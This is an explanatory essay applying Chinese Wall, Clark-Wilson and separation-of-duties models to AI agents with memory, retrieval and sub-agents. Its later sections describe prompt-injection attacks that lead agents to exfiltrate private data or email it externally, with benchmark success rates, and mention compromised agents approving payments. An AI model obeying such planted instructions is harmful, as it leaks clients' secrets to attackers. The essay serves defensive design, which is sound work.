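# Chinese Walls, separation of duties and well-formed transactions for AI agents with memory and retrieval

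## What were these models built for, and what is different about an AI agent?

The Chinese Wall model, the Clark-Wilson integrity model and separation of duties all limit what one person inside an organisation may learn or do. Computer scientists wrote down the first two in the late 1980s, while separation of duties is an accounting practice much older than computers. Banks, auditors and law firms use such rules to keep one client's secrets from the people who advise its rival, and to stop an employee from both requesting and approving a payment. Such firms have begun to give their staff AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. All three sets of rules were made for human workers, and agents differ from human workers in ways that matter for each set.

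Suppose an advisory firm has three clients, Oil Company A, Oil Company B and Bank A. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) used the same three companies to introduce the Chinese Wall model. In the model, everything the firm holds on one client is that client's company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. The two oil companies share a class, and the bank is in another. Oil Company A has told the firm it will bid $400 million for an offshore licence, and Oil Company B wants the same licence. The firm also keeps accounts and pays suppliers. It now gives its whole staff one AI agent, which can search the files, draft reports, keep notes from one task to the next and prepare payments.

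### Two commercial worries and a military one

An analyst who has seen Oil Company A's bid cannot advise Oil Company B as though she did not know the figure, so any advice she later gives B is suspect, even if she means well. A clerk at the same firm can steal from it without reading anything confidential if he can enter an invoice from a fake supplier, approve the payment and adjust the ledger to match. Security engineers call the first concern confidentiality and the second integrity, meaning that the records are correct and that nobody can falsify them.

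Military security addressed a different risk, that someone with a low clearance would read a highly secret document. In the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard formal version from the 1970s, every document has a classification (such as confidential or secret) and one or more categories. Every person has a clearance and a need-to-know list. A person may read a document if their clearance is high enough and their list includes the document's categories. The decision doesn't depend on what they have read before.

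That scheme fits the advisory firm badly. Oil Company A's plans are no more secret than Oil Company B's, and the firm may trust all its analysts equally. An analyst can open either company's files, but once she has opened one company's files, she can't open the other's.

Brewer and Nash tried to express the Chinese Wall policy in Bell-LaPadula terms. The obvious way is to give each analyst a need-to-know list in advance, with one company from each conflict-of-interest class on it. But if the analyst for Oil Company B falls ill and the manager wants a colleague with Oil Company A on her list to step in, the switch is safe only if the colleague has never opened an Oil Company A file, and Bell-LaPadula doesn't record whether she has. Putting every company on everybody's list restores the freedom to choose but removes the wall. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula can capture either the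 compulsory part of the policy or the free-choice part, but not both. The policy also mattered legally, because the London Stock Exchange's requirements on such walls had the authority of law in Britain, and in some countries a firm that could show it had enforced the policy had a defence against charges of insider dealing.

Clark and Wilson had opened the wider argument two years earlier, with a paper comparing military and commercial security. It prompted a workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October 1987, which, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, laid a foundation for defining a model of information integrity. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then still the National Bureau of Standards.)

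The Chinese Wall model is meant to keep an analyst from learning the secrets of two rival companies. She can choose any client, but she then loses access to the files of that client's competitors. The system therefore has to keep an access history, a record of who has read what.

The Clark-Wilson model addresses falsified records by allowing changes to protected data only through well-formed transactions, which are certified procedures that keep the data valid. For example, a clerk posts an invoice through an approved program instead of editing the ledger by hand.

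Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive operation. At the firm, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve its payment.

### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide for developers, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Software around the model assembles a text called the context, which contains the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model generates a continuation of this text. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, such as a search for "offshore licence" in the client files, ordinary code runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) notes that tool results, the model's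 own reasoning and the user's messages all accumulate in the context.

The model itself retains nothing of the task between calls. The agent seems to remember the start of the conversation because the software supplies that text to the model again. A session is one run of an agent, from the start of a task until the software discards its context. An agent with no other storage carries nothing over from one session to the next.

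Contexts have a maximum size, and models use the material in them less reliably as they fill up, so developers compress them. In compaction, the model summarises a context that is nearly full and the agent carries on from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code keeps the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. Another technique hands part of the work to a sub-agent with a fresh context. The sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of one or two thousand. For the advisory firm, a summary of Oil Company A's bid file is a problem because it is a new piece of text, which can contain the $400 million figure without showing where it came from.

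### Four places where the bid can sit

The agent can hold that figure in its context, in its persistent memory, in a document index or in its weights.

The context is the easiest of these to reason about. The figure enters the context when a tool returns the file or an analyst types the figure in. It can then influence everything the agent writes for the rest of the session, and it disappears when the software discards the context.

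Persistent memory is the notes, summaries or records that an agent stores in one session and can read in later ones. An agent might write "client expects to pay about 400 for the licence" at the end of a task on Monday and load the note on Thursday, when it is working for somebody else. Agents with larger contexts still need this storage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a longer context does not provide storage across sessions, deletion or access control.

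Retrieval means searching an index of documents and placing the results in the model's context. The firm's staff wrote these documents, mostly before the firm had an agent and for other purposes, and one index may cover all the clients. Retrieval and memory can run on the same database, which makes them easy to confuse. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, distinguish them by the decisions each requires. Retrieval mainly requires finding the right passage. With memory, somebody or something must also decide what to store, when to update it, how to settle contradictions and when to delete.

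Finally, a model can carry information in its weights, the numbers set by training that hold what it has learned. If the firm trains a model further on its past reports to teach it the house style, the model may also learn the bid. The bid would then be present from the start of every session, for every user, and no tool call or file access would show when it entered.

Surveys often count three kinds of storage instead of four. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), for example, distinguishes the weights, the context window and external storage. We split external storage in two because the agent writes its own memory, whereas people fill the document store, so a rule that controls writing will treat the two quite differently. The larger divide is between the weights and everything else. Judging from a literature review rather than measurements, Han and colleagues rate storage outside the model as the strongest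 for tracing where information came from, for permissions and for records of deletion, and storage inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion. This is because a fact in the weights is spread across billions of numbers, so it has no single address where it can be found, as a database note does.

### Subjects, objects, labels and the policy gate

Access control relies on a few basic terms, most of which are harder to apply to AI agents. An object is a stored item of information, such as a file, a record or a memory entry. A subject is whoever or whatever an access rule applies to. A label marks data with its source or sensitivity and should carry over to anything derived from that data, so a summary of Oil Company A's bid file should also have Oil Company A's label. In one of the definitions that NIST collects, access control is the decision to permit or deny a subject access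 to objects.

A policy gate is code outside the model that makes this decision for each access or action. Suppose an analyst working for Oil Company B asks the agent about rival bidders, and the model generates a request for Oil Company A's bid file. The request goes first to the gate, which checks the subject's identity, the company named on the file's label and the access history. The gate refuses the request, and only a notice of refusal enters the context. Telling the model in its context to leave Oil Company A's files alone can't replace the gate, because whether the agent obeys depends on what the model generates, and other text in the context can override the instruction. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the example of a document that contains the words "also copy Bob". The document is supposed to be data, but a model may act on those words as if they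 were an order.

Wei and Xiong therefore never rely on the model to judge policy. They treat the agent as "a talented, corruptible employee whose proposals are always checked at the boundary". They provide proofs for their design but have not measured it in operation. Many existing systems lack even a basic identity check. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. About two in five exposed tools without requiring callers to prove their identity.

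### The worker that the models assume

For each of the three models, we need to know which facts about a human worker it relies on and whether they are also true of an AI agent.

Identity is the most basic of these facts. General definitions of a subject are broad enough to include software. NIST's glossary entry for *subject* covers any individual, process or device that causes information to flow, although it also cites one set of guidelines that limits the term to natural persons. Brewer and Nash applied their rules to human beings and warned against treating each combination of a user and a running program as a separate subject, since a user could then read both oil companies' files by opening them in two programs. Agents reopen this loophole on a larger scale. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) notes that conventional identity systems assume long-lived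 human accounts, while agents are short-lived and act for many users at once. If every session at the advisory firm counts as a new subject, the agent can read Oil Company A's files in one session and Oil Company B's in the next. If the agent as a whole is one subject, then once one analyst uses it to open an Oil Company A file, everyone else's sessions lose access to Oil Company B's files. In an August 2026 blog post, NIST recommended giving agents their own identifiers and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. This establishes who is responsible for an action, but enforcing a wall also requires knowing what information the agent already holds.

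The Chinese Wall model also treats a user as possessing only the information on the computer that the user has previously accessed. This was always a simplification, since analysts also share information in conversation. It was tolerable because the record of access is permanent and people cannot reliably forget on request. An agent may hold less information than its access history shows, or more. If it reads a bid, then loses its context and keeps no notes, it has forgotten the bid, so a permanent record may be stricter than necessary. An agent with the bid in its weights has information that does not appear in any access history.

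The Clark-Wilson model relies on people working through programs whose behaviour somebody has certified beforehand. Wei and Xiong object that "an agent is a subject that writes its own program." Asked for a report, an agent may draft one from approved records on the firm's own machines, or it may send the same records to an outside analysis service. The user specified neither plan and may never see which one the agent chose. The same difficulty affects the older principle of least privilege, which grants each worker only the access that the job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST discussion draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply this principle when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. They also ask how an agent changes the sensitivity of data by combining them, and whether the user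 is entitled to see the combined answer. These questions remain open at NIST, whose *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project is still collecting comments. The project's draft scope excludes systems that only retrieve documents and models that work from their training data alone.

Separation of duties assumes two people, each with their own judgement and something to lose. At the advisory firm, one agent session could prepare the payment to a supplier and another could approve it. The log would show two names, as the rule requires, but both sessions might run on the same model and use the same notes. Enterprise Security Tech's report on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies describes a simpler version of this problem, in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or alter contracts while the audit log looks in order.

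## How does the Chinese Wall model work, and what does it assume?

Brewer and Nash modeled the wall as a table that records who has opened which file, plus two rules that use the table, one for reading and one for writing. Most of the later argument about the model concerns the writing rule.

### Labels and the access history

Every object in the model has a label with two parts. One part, $y$, names the object's company dataset, and the other, $x$, names its conflict-of-interest class. Oil Company A's bid file has $y$ = Oil Company A and $x$ = petroleum. Axiom 1 ties the parts together:

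$$y(o_1) = y(o_2) \implies x(o_1) = x(o_2)$$

Two files about the same company always belong to the same conflict-of-interest class. A company can therefore belong to only one class, which is a strong assumption about how companies compete.

The access history is a matrix $N$ with a row for every subject and a column for every object. The entry $N(s, o)$ is true if subject $s$ has, or has had, access to object $o$. Every entry starts false (axiom 3), and a subject whose row is entirely false can open any object (axiom 4). When the system grants a request, it sets the matching entry to true, and no rule sets it back to false.

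### The read rule

Under axiom 2, subject $s$ may access object $o$ if and only if every object $o'$ already marked true in the subject's row satisfies

$$x(o') \neq x(o) \quad \text{or} \quad y(o') = y(o)$$

In words, everything the subject has opened so far must come either from a different conflict-of-interest class or from the same company.

Ann is a new analyst at the advisory firm. Her row is empty, so she may open any client's files, and she picks Oil Company A's. She then asks for Bank A's accounts, and the system grants the request because the bank is in a different class. When she asks for Oil Company B's files, the system refuses because she has not opened that company's files before and has already opened those of another company in the petroleum class. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would now refuse her Oil Company A instead. Brewer and Nash describe the wall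 as closing around her first client and then changing shape as she works to include each new client from another class.

The paper's first two theorems show that axiom 2 works as intended. Theorem 1 says that once a subject has opened an object, the only other objects it can open are in the same company dataset or in a different class. To prove this, suppose Ann had opened files from both oil companies. When she asked for the second file, the first was already in her row, with the same class and a different company, so axiom 2 would have blocked the request. It follows that a subject can access at most one company dataset in each class, which is theorem 2.

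Under Theorem 3, a firm needs at least $n$ subjects to cover a class of $n$ rival companies, since no subject may read the files of two rivals. The largest class therefore sets the minimum headcount. That number is enough only if the analysts coordinate their choices. In Brewer and Nash's example, five analysts each advise a different car maker but all pick Oil Company A as their petroleum client, which leaves nobody who may open Oil Company B's files.

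### Information that everyone may read

An analyst who advises Oil Company A will want to compare it with the rest of the industry, but the read rule prevents this. The model makes an exception for sanitised information, which is client information disguised so that its source can't be identified. This information goes into a dataset, $y_0$, which is the only member of its own class, $x_0$ (axiom 5). Because that class contains no rival dataset, everyone can read the sanitised information under the read rule.

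Sanitisation works only if there is enough data to stop readers from inferring where a figure came from. The advisory firm has only two oil clients, so if it circulates their average drilling cost, anyone who knows Oil Company A's cost can work out Oil Company B's by doubling the average and subtracting A's. Brewer and Nash acknowledged this inference problem but did not address it in their paper. They assumed that sanitisation is possible and said that experience supported this, citing a conference paper by Brewer.

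### The leak through the bank's files

The read rule alone leaves a gap. Suppose a second analyst, Ben, advises Oil Company B and Bank A. With one file per client, the matrix looks like this:

| | Oil Company A | Oil Company B | Bank A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | true | false | true |
| Ben | false | true | true |

Both rows obey the read rule. But Ann might copy Oil Company A's bid into a Bank A file, perhaps a memo about the bank's lending to the oil industry. Ben can open that memo. He would then know both oil companies' plans without having opened an Oil Company A file, and the matrix would show no violation.

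Axiom 6, the write rule, closes the gap. It permits subject $s$ to write to object $o$ if and only if the read rule allows $s$ access to $o$ and there is no object $o'$ that $s$ can read for which

$$y(o') \neq y(o) \quad \text{and} \quad y(o') \neq y_0$$

A subject may write to a client's files only if it cannot read any other client's unsanitised information. Ann can read Oil Company A's files, so the system blocks her from writing to Bank A's, which keeps the bid out of the memo.

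Theorem 4 is the general result that unsanitised information stays inside its own company dataset, while sanitised information can flow anywhere. It holds because every flow that the write rule allows either stays within one dataset or starts from the sanitised one, and so does any chain of such flows. The proof printed in 1989 is weaker because it collects every chain of flows that could exist without the write rule and only then deletes the pairs that the rule forbids, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

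Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024), in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, also found Brewer and Nash's notion of information flow too loose by modern standards. They tightened the definitions and used them to prove all the original theorems, checking the proofs by computer.

### What the write rule costs

Under the write rule, a subject that has read two clients' unsanitised data cannot write to any client's files, a consequence that Brewer and Nash did not spell out. Ann, for example, has opened unsanitised files from Oil Company A and Bank A. Her access to each client's files blocks her from writing to the other's, and both block her from writing to any third client's. The block is permanent because records of access are never removed from the matrix.

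Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, drew this conclusion and called it unacceptable for any system meant to be more than a read-only store. A consultant could work normally with one client but could no longer write anything once assigned a second. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, made a similar complaint and proposed letting the conflict-of-interest relation change as subjects write, so that the system builds extra walls instead of refusing the write.

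A user can also lose write access partway through a task. Say Ann has spent a week drafting a report in Oil Company A's files, with full permission to save it. She then opens one Bank A file. The read rule allows this, but she can no longer save her report, and she doesn't gain the right to write for the bank either. Capozucca and colleagues call this write revocation and regard it as the main novelty of the model, though the original paper leaves it implicit. They propose a second matrix that lists current write permissions, so that a revocation is visible when it happens. They also note that an established Unix implementation of Chinese Walls uses its own mechanism instead of the write rule. They suggest this may be partly because the rule requires a new check before every write while certain other operations wait.

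The axioms don't describe how sanitised information enters the system. Anyone who has read a client's raw figures is also barred from writing to the sanitised dataset, because those figures are unsanitised and belong to a different dataset. The people who know what needs disguising therefore can't file the disguised version.

How severe this is depends on what "can read" means in the write rule. In the formal notation of the 1989 annex, it covers only objects that the subject has already accessed. *On the Design and Testing of Authorization Systems*, Sharifi's 2013 doctoral thesis, includes everything the subject would be allowed to open. On that interpretation, Ann can't write even while Oil Company A is her only client, because she would be allowed to open Bank A's files next. Sharifi showed that a subject could then write to a client's files only if all the firm's clients belonged to a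 single conflict-of-interest class.

Capozucca and colleagues found another ambiguity, over whether a subject that has read nothing yet may write to any client's files. They could not agree on how to resolve it, though both interpretations preserve confidentiality. The permissive interpretation allows these writes because the subject has no secrets to leak. After its first read, the subject can still edit one client's files, and after reading a second client's files it can only read. The strict interpretation counts writing to a client's file as access, so the wall applies from the first write.

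Even on the milder interpretation, the write rule forbids many harmless writes. If Ann puts the bid in a Bank A memo, it does no harm until someone who has seen Oil Company B's files opens the memo. Sharifi therefore designed an enforcement scheme that tracks which datasets have contributed information to each subject and object. The scheme blocks a read or write only when it would bring two rivals' information together. Ann can write her memo, but the memo then counts as containing Oil Company A's information, so Ben can't open it.

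Under this arrangement, Ben was entitled to read every Bank A file until Ann's memo, which he had nothing to do with, made one of them off limits to him. Sharifi proved that any scheme that permits everything harmless must let one subject's actions restrict another's in this way.

*A New Distributed Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* (Fehis, Nouali and Kechadi, 2016) develops a similar idea for cloud computing by building a second wall around each object. An object that has received Oil Company A's data can't also receive Oil Company B's, and the server that hosts the object keeps the object's list of allied and conflicting companies. In effect, labels in both designs follow information into whatever people or programs derive from it. Brewer and Nash's objects have fixed labels, so without the write rule, Ann's memo would still be labeled a Bank A file whatever she put in it.

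### Could the military model have done the job?

Brewer and Nash borrowed the vocabulary of subjects, objects and labels from Bell-LaPadula so that they could compare the two models. In their translation, sanitised and unsanitised information have different classifications, and each company has its own category. With three classes of three companies each, there are 27 need-to-know lists that name one company from each class. Once the firm has assigned these lists, both of Bell-LaPadula's rules work correctly.

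The translation fails in the case of the analyst who fell ill, because Bell-LaPadula has no equivalent of the matrix $N$. Brewer and Nash therefore treated the Chinese Wall as a separate model.

Sandhu disagreed. He argued that both this conclusion and the write block resulted from Brewer and Nash's mistake of using the word "subject" for three different things. A user is a human with exactly one identity on the system. A principal is a capacity in which the user logs in, such as Ann working for Oil Company A. A subject, in Sandhu's usage, is a running program with the permissions of the principal that started it.

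His labels have one slot for each conflict-of-interest class. At the advisory firm, each label has a petroleum slot and a banking slot, and either can be empty. An Oil Company A file has the label [Oil Company A, –], a document that combines information from Ann's two clients has [Oil Company A, Bank A], and public information has [–, –]. No label can include both oil companies, because they would need the same slot.

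One label dominates another if it has the same entry in every slot the other has filled, so [Oil Company A, Bank A] dominates [Oil Company A, –]. The labels form a lattice, so any two have a lowest label that dominates both. If the two name rival companies, the only label that dominates both is a special top label, which Sandhu never assigns to any program.

Ann's own label starts as [–, –]. It rises as she reads and never falls, and the system refuses any request that would push it to the top, which reproduces the read rule. Writing works differently because her programs have fixed labels. In the morning she logs in as [Oil Company A, –], and every program she starts keeps that label for as long as it runs. Under the ordinary Bell-LaPadula rules, a program can read objects whose labels its own label dominates and write to objects whose labels dominate its own. Her word processor can therefore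 open and save Oil Company A's files. In the afternoon she logs in as [–, Bank A] and writes for the bank. She can serve both clients, but no program working with Oil Company A's files can put the bid into a file labelled for the bank alone.

Ann could still remember the bid and type it into a Bank A memo. Sandhu accepted this risk because a dishonest consultant can always leak information by telephone. He thought a computer system should concentrate on Trojan horses, which are programs with hidden hostile code, and that we should trust consultants to be honest. The write rule gives up most of the system's usefulness to stop Ann from leaking information through the computer that she could still leak by phone.

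Whether this refutes Brewer and Nash depends partly on what counts as Bell-LaPadula. The programs in Sandhu's scheme follow the Bell-LaPadula rules exactly, but the system also has to keep Ann's own label up to date. That label is a kind of access history, recording one company per class instead of every file. Sandhu's stronger point is the practical one that separating people from their programs removes the write block. Ann still can't open two rivals' files through two different programs, because her own label caps the labels of everything she runs.

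AI agents fit this division badly. An agent is a program that acts for a user, so it would be one of Sandhu's subjects, with a fixed label and no assumption that it can be trusted. Yet an agent with persistent memory can do what Ann does at lunch and recall one client's secrets while working for another. Sandhu was willing to trust people with that ability, but he gave no reason to trust programs with it.

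### When conflicts do not form classes

Sandhu kept the assumption that every company belongs to exactly one conflict-of-interest class. Lin (1989), in *Chinese wall security policy*, had challenged it the year the original model appeared. If A shares a class with B, and B shares it with C, then A shares it with C, but conflict isn't transitive in this way. Fehis and colleagues report Lin's example of the relation "in cold war with". The United States was in a cold war with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union was in one with the United Kingdom, but it doesn't follow that the United States was in one with the United Kingdom. Gupta (2009), in *Chinese Wall Security Policy*, a master's project that Lin supervised, generalises the point to any two friends with a common rival. Each friend belongs in a class with the rival but not with the other friend, so the classes overlap.

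Suppose the advisory firm takes on a conglomerate that drills for oil and runs a bank. The conglomerate competes with both Oil Company A and Bank A, which don't compete with each other. Axiom 1 requires the firm to put the conglomerate in a single class. If the firm chooses petroleum, an analyst can read the conglomerate's files and then those of Bank A, its rival. Merging the petroleum and banking classes would prevent that, but it would also stop Ann from advising both Oil Company A and Bank A, even though advising both harms nobody.

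Lin's repair replaces the classes with a list of conflicting pairs. Conflict is symmetric, meaning that if A conflicts with B then B conflicts with A, and no company conflicts with itself. A subject may open a company's files unless that company conflicts with one whose files the subject has already opened.

Theorem 3 also has to change. The minimum number of analysts becomes the smallest number of groups into which the firm can divide its clients without putting two conflicting clients in the same group. This is a graph colouring problem. If A conflicts with B, B with C, and C with D, two analysts are enough, one for A and C and the other for B and D.

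A list of conflicting pairs is less orderly than a set of classes. Lin later tried to restore that order by requiring that, whenever two companies conflict, every other company conflicts with at least one of them. The companies then fall into groups of allies, with walls between the groups, and the theorems hold again in a modified form. For example, unsanitised information now stays within a group of allies instead of a single company's dataset.

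The condition is too strict. Fehis and colleagues object that it rules out realistic cases such as the chain from A to D. It also doesn't allow a company that conflicts with neither of two conflicting companies. This rules out even the advisory firm's original three clients, because the two oil companies conflict with each other and Bank A conflicts with neither.

Later researchers, including Sharifi as well as Fehis and colleagues, have generally kept Lin's pairs without the extra condition. Capozucca and colleagues describe a non-transitive conflict relation as mainstream, and suspect that Brewer and Nash adopted the simpler structure mainly to ease the comparison with Bell-LaPadula. In 2016, however, Fehis and colleagues were still finding cloud systems built on disjoint classes.

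Some of the criticism goes too far. Lin wrote in a later book chapter, *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, that the original proof has a major flaw, and Gupta concluded that the theory collapses. The computer-checked proofs are evidence against this, because they keep one class per object and the theorems still follow. Lin's objection does apply to the model's assumption that clients sort into separate industries. A firm whose clients do can use the 1989 version unchanged, and any other firm should list the pairs of clients that conflict.

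### Four assumptions

Brewer and Nash stated assumptions 1 to 3 in the paper. Assumption 4 is implicit in the way the matrix works.

1. A user possesses only information that is held on the computer and that the user has previously accessed. This is what allows a row of the matrix to stand for the contents of somebody's head.

2. The subject is a human being, and not a pairing of a user with a running program. Each person therefore has exactly one row. If Ann had a row for each program she uses, theorem 2 would be true of each row and false of Ann. Brewer and Nash did add two axioms that limit which programs a user may run and which objects each program may open, to make the model compatible with Clark-Wilson, but the access history still belongs to the person.

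3. Sanitisation is possible. Everyone can read the sanitised dataset, and theorem 4 lets its contents flow anywhere. If a reader can work out which company a disguised figure came from, that figure has crossed the wall without breaking a single rule.

4. The access history is complete and permanent. Axiom 3 starts every subject with an empty row, which is correct only for someone who arrives knowing nothing about any client. Sandhu noticed this and added in a footnote that a user who has seen company information in another system should start with a label that reflects it. As for permanence, Sharifi's version keeps counting a read even after the system has destroyed the file.

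## Can a wall be enforced on an agent within one session?

The 1989 model gives each person one row in the access history. When an agent opens the files, the firm has to decide whose row records the read. It has at least five options: the person who gave the task, the agent's own network identity, the session, the sub-agents that the session starts, and the underlying model. At the advisory firm, Ann advises Oil Company A and Ben advises Oil Company B, and in their case each option either lets a secret through or blocks far too much.

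### Whose row records the read?

Suppose the gate attributes every read to the human user who asked for it, and Ann and Ben are both in a group chat with the agent. Ann asks for a summary of Oil Company A's bid, and the gate marks the file in her row. Ben then asks in the same chat what a winning bid might look like. The agent can answer him without reading a file, because the $400 million figure from Company A's bid is already in its context. The gate therefore has no request to check and doesn't mark the file in Ben's row.

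Tracking reads by the agent's identity fails differently. If the firm runs a research agent and a drafting agent under separate identities, Ann can get Oil Company A's files through one and Oil Company B's through the other. Neither agent has broken the rule, but Ann has seen both bids. Giving all the firm's agents a single identity would prevent this, but once one analyst had used an agent to read Oil Company A's files, no other analyst could use one to read Oil Company B's.

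A row for each session matches what the agent can draw on, as long as only the context carries information. But Ann can get round the wall by starting a second session.

If each sub-agent has its own row, the leak happens inside a single task. An agent reviewing the petroleum sector might start one sub-agent on Oil Company A's files and another on Oil Company B's. Neither sub-agent breaks the read rule, but both return summaries to the session that started them. That session then holds both bids without opening any files. Ann's Bank A memo leaked the bid in the same way.

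The underlying model is the least useful choice of subject. Every session at the firm may run on the same weights, so the model's row in the access history would soon block nearly everyone, even though reading a file into a context doesn't change the weights. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that tasks sharing one model can have different identities and permissions.

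The firm can close these gaps by keeping two rows and having the gate mark each read in both. Ann's row is permanent, because she remembers what she reads. The session's row covers the session and all its sub-agents, and lasts as long as their contexts do. In a session with one user, the session's row doesn't change what the read rule allows, since everything in it is also in the user's row. In the group chat, Ben may join only if his own row permits every file already marked in the session's row. The gate can also apply the write rule to the session's short history instead of Ann's long one.

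Recent agent designs also define the subject as a composite. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats the subject as a chain of principals bound to a session, running from the human through the main agent to its sub-agents. The gate decides each request by who is acting and where they stand in the chain. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) builds an agent's identity from several parts, including the running software, the task and often the client program and session, and keeps it distinct from the employee's identity. An auditor can use those identifiers to find out who acted and for whom, but a wall also needs a record of what each session has read.

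### Cheap sessions and expensive analysts

Brewer and Nash's theorem 3 sets the minimum number of human analysts a firm needs. An extra agent session costs little, so a firm with five car makers as clients can run five sessions, each confined to one client.

The write rule is also less restrictive when sessions are easy to start. A session that has opened only Oil Company A's files can still write to them, and Ann can run another session for Bank A at the same time. Sandhu's separate logins let human users do the same, but required them to log in again for each client.

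The sessions count as separate subjects only if they share no state. Two sessions that write to the same notebook can pass the bid between them, so they count as one subject under the theorem. A shared cache has the same effect. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast access to its source.

The theorem still applies to the people who read the agents' reports. If Ann reads the output of both oil companies' sessions, she sees information from both companies, however carefully the firm separated the sessions. The firm still needs different people to advise the two companies, even though it can easily add agents.

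### Forbidden combinations of actions

Most permission systems check each request on its own. An agent allowed to read the bid file and send email can therefore email the bid to anyone. It might do this by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in a document or message.

In Muruaga's design, the decision depends on what has already happened in the session. Each participant in the chain has a scope $S = (R, A, D, X)$, which lists the resources it may use ($R$), the types of action it may take ($A$), the classes of data it may handle ($D$) and the pairs of actions that may not both occur in one session ($X$). When an agent delegates work, the gate compares the agent's scope with that of the sub-agent's role. The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that both scopes allow, and it inherits every forbidden pair from either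 scope.

Permissions can therefore only shrink on the way down, and prohibitions can only accumulate. The gate also records the session's actions. If $X$ contains the pair "read confidential file" and "send externally", the gate refuses either action once the agent has taken the other. For leaks that take more steps, the gate can also forbid ordered sequences, such as reading a file, copying it to a new document and sending that document to a colleague.

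Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that every such outcome requires both actions of at least one pair in $X$. The proof resembles that of Brewer and Nash's first theorem. Once the agent has taken one action of a pair, that action is in the history, so the gate refuses the other. The proof holds only if the gate handles one request at a time. If two sub-agents request the two actions of a pair at the same moment, and the gate checks both requests before recording either, it allows both.

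Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks. The test inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model, rather than waiting for a model to fall for an attack. Without the gate, 75% to 100% of the attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the domain and the type of attack, and with the gate none did. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for those that altered records or calendars.

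The agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gate refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting it. The largest drop in the strict setting was in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

The zero depends on the list of forbidden pairs. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts at data theft, but after Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% succeeded. At the advisory firm, the equivalent mistake is forgetting to record that two clients compete. Even a correct list fails if the software misclassifies a tool. On a third benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the software treated two kinds of export tool as ordinary writing.

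The AgentDojo results also don't establish that the gate needs a history, although a Chinese Wall does need one. In a comparison on the same benchmark, Progent, which checks individual tool calls and their arguments against a policy, also let no attacks through with handwritten policies. The two systems completed similar shares of the tasks in the two domains that Muruaga compared.

Muruaga distinguishes his design from Brewer and Nash's because theirs restricts access to objects and his restricts combinations of actions, but his could also enforce their read rule. His published rules use broad types such as "read", so opening Oil Company A's file and opening Oil Company B's count as the same type of action, but whoever deploys the system chooses the types. If the firm gave the agent a separate reading tool for each client, it could add the two oil companies' tools to $X$ as a forbidden pair,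 and the gate would then enforce the read rule for the whole session, including for sub-agents. The firm would also have to switch off the feature that lets a task's declared purpose override a forbidden pair. Because $X$ is a list of pairs, it would also handle Lin's non-transitive conflicts without classes.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known forbidden combination for agents comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can then use prompt injection to make the agent send out the private data. In a case Willison describes, a single set of GitHub tools supplied all three: it could read public issues that anyone might have filed, open private repositories and publish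 pull requests.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three in the same context requires supervision, such as human approval.

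The three capabilities in the Rule of Two resemble the companies in a conflict-of-interest class. Each is harmless alone, and the subject may start with any of them, but its earlier choices determine what remains available. The Chinese Wall permits at most one company from each class, while the Rule of Two permits at most two of the three capabilities. No pair of capabilities conflicts, so the rule can't be expressed as a list of conflicting pairs, which is all that Lin's version of the wall has.

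Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, in *Innocent until combined*, describe a working version for Databricks' Omnigent software. In their demonstration, an attacker files a support ticket that tells the agent to fetch confidential revenue figures and email them to an outside address. The policy lets the agent read both the ticket and the figures, records that it has done so, and blocks the email. It allows an email when the agent handles a routine password-reset ticket and reads no private data. A human decides in advance which tools count as private or untrusted, because an attacker could persuade an agent with that power to reclassify the revenue file as public. The policy can also treat instructions to a sub-agent as untrusted, because they come from another agent. The demonstration is the vendor's own and covers one attack, so it is better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how effective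 it is.

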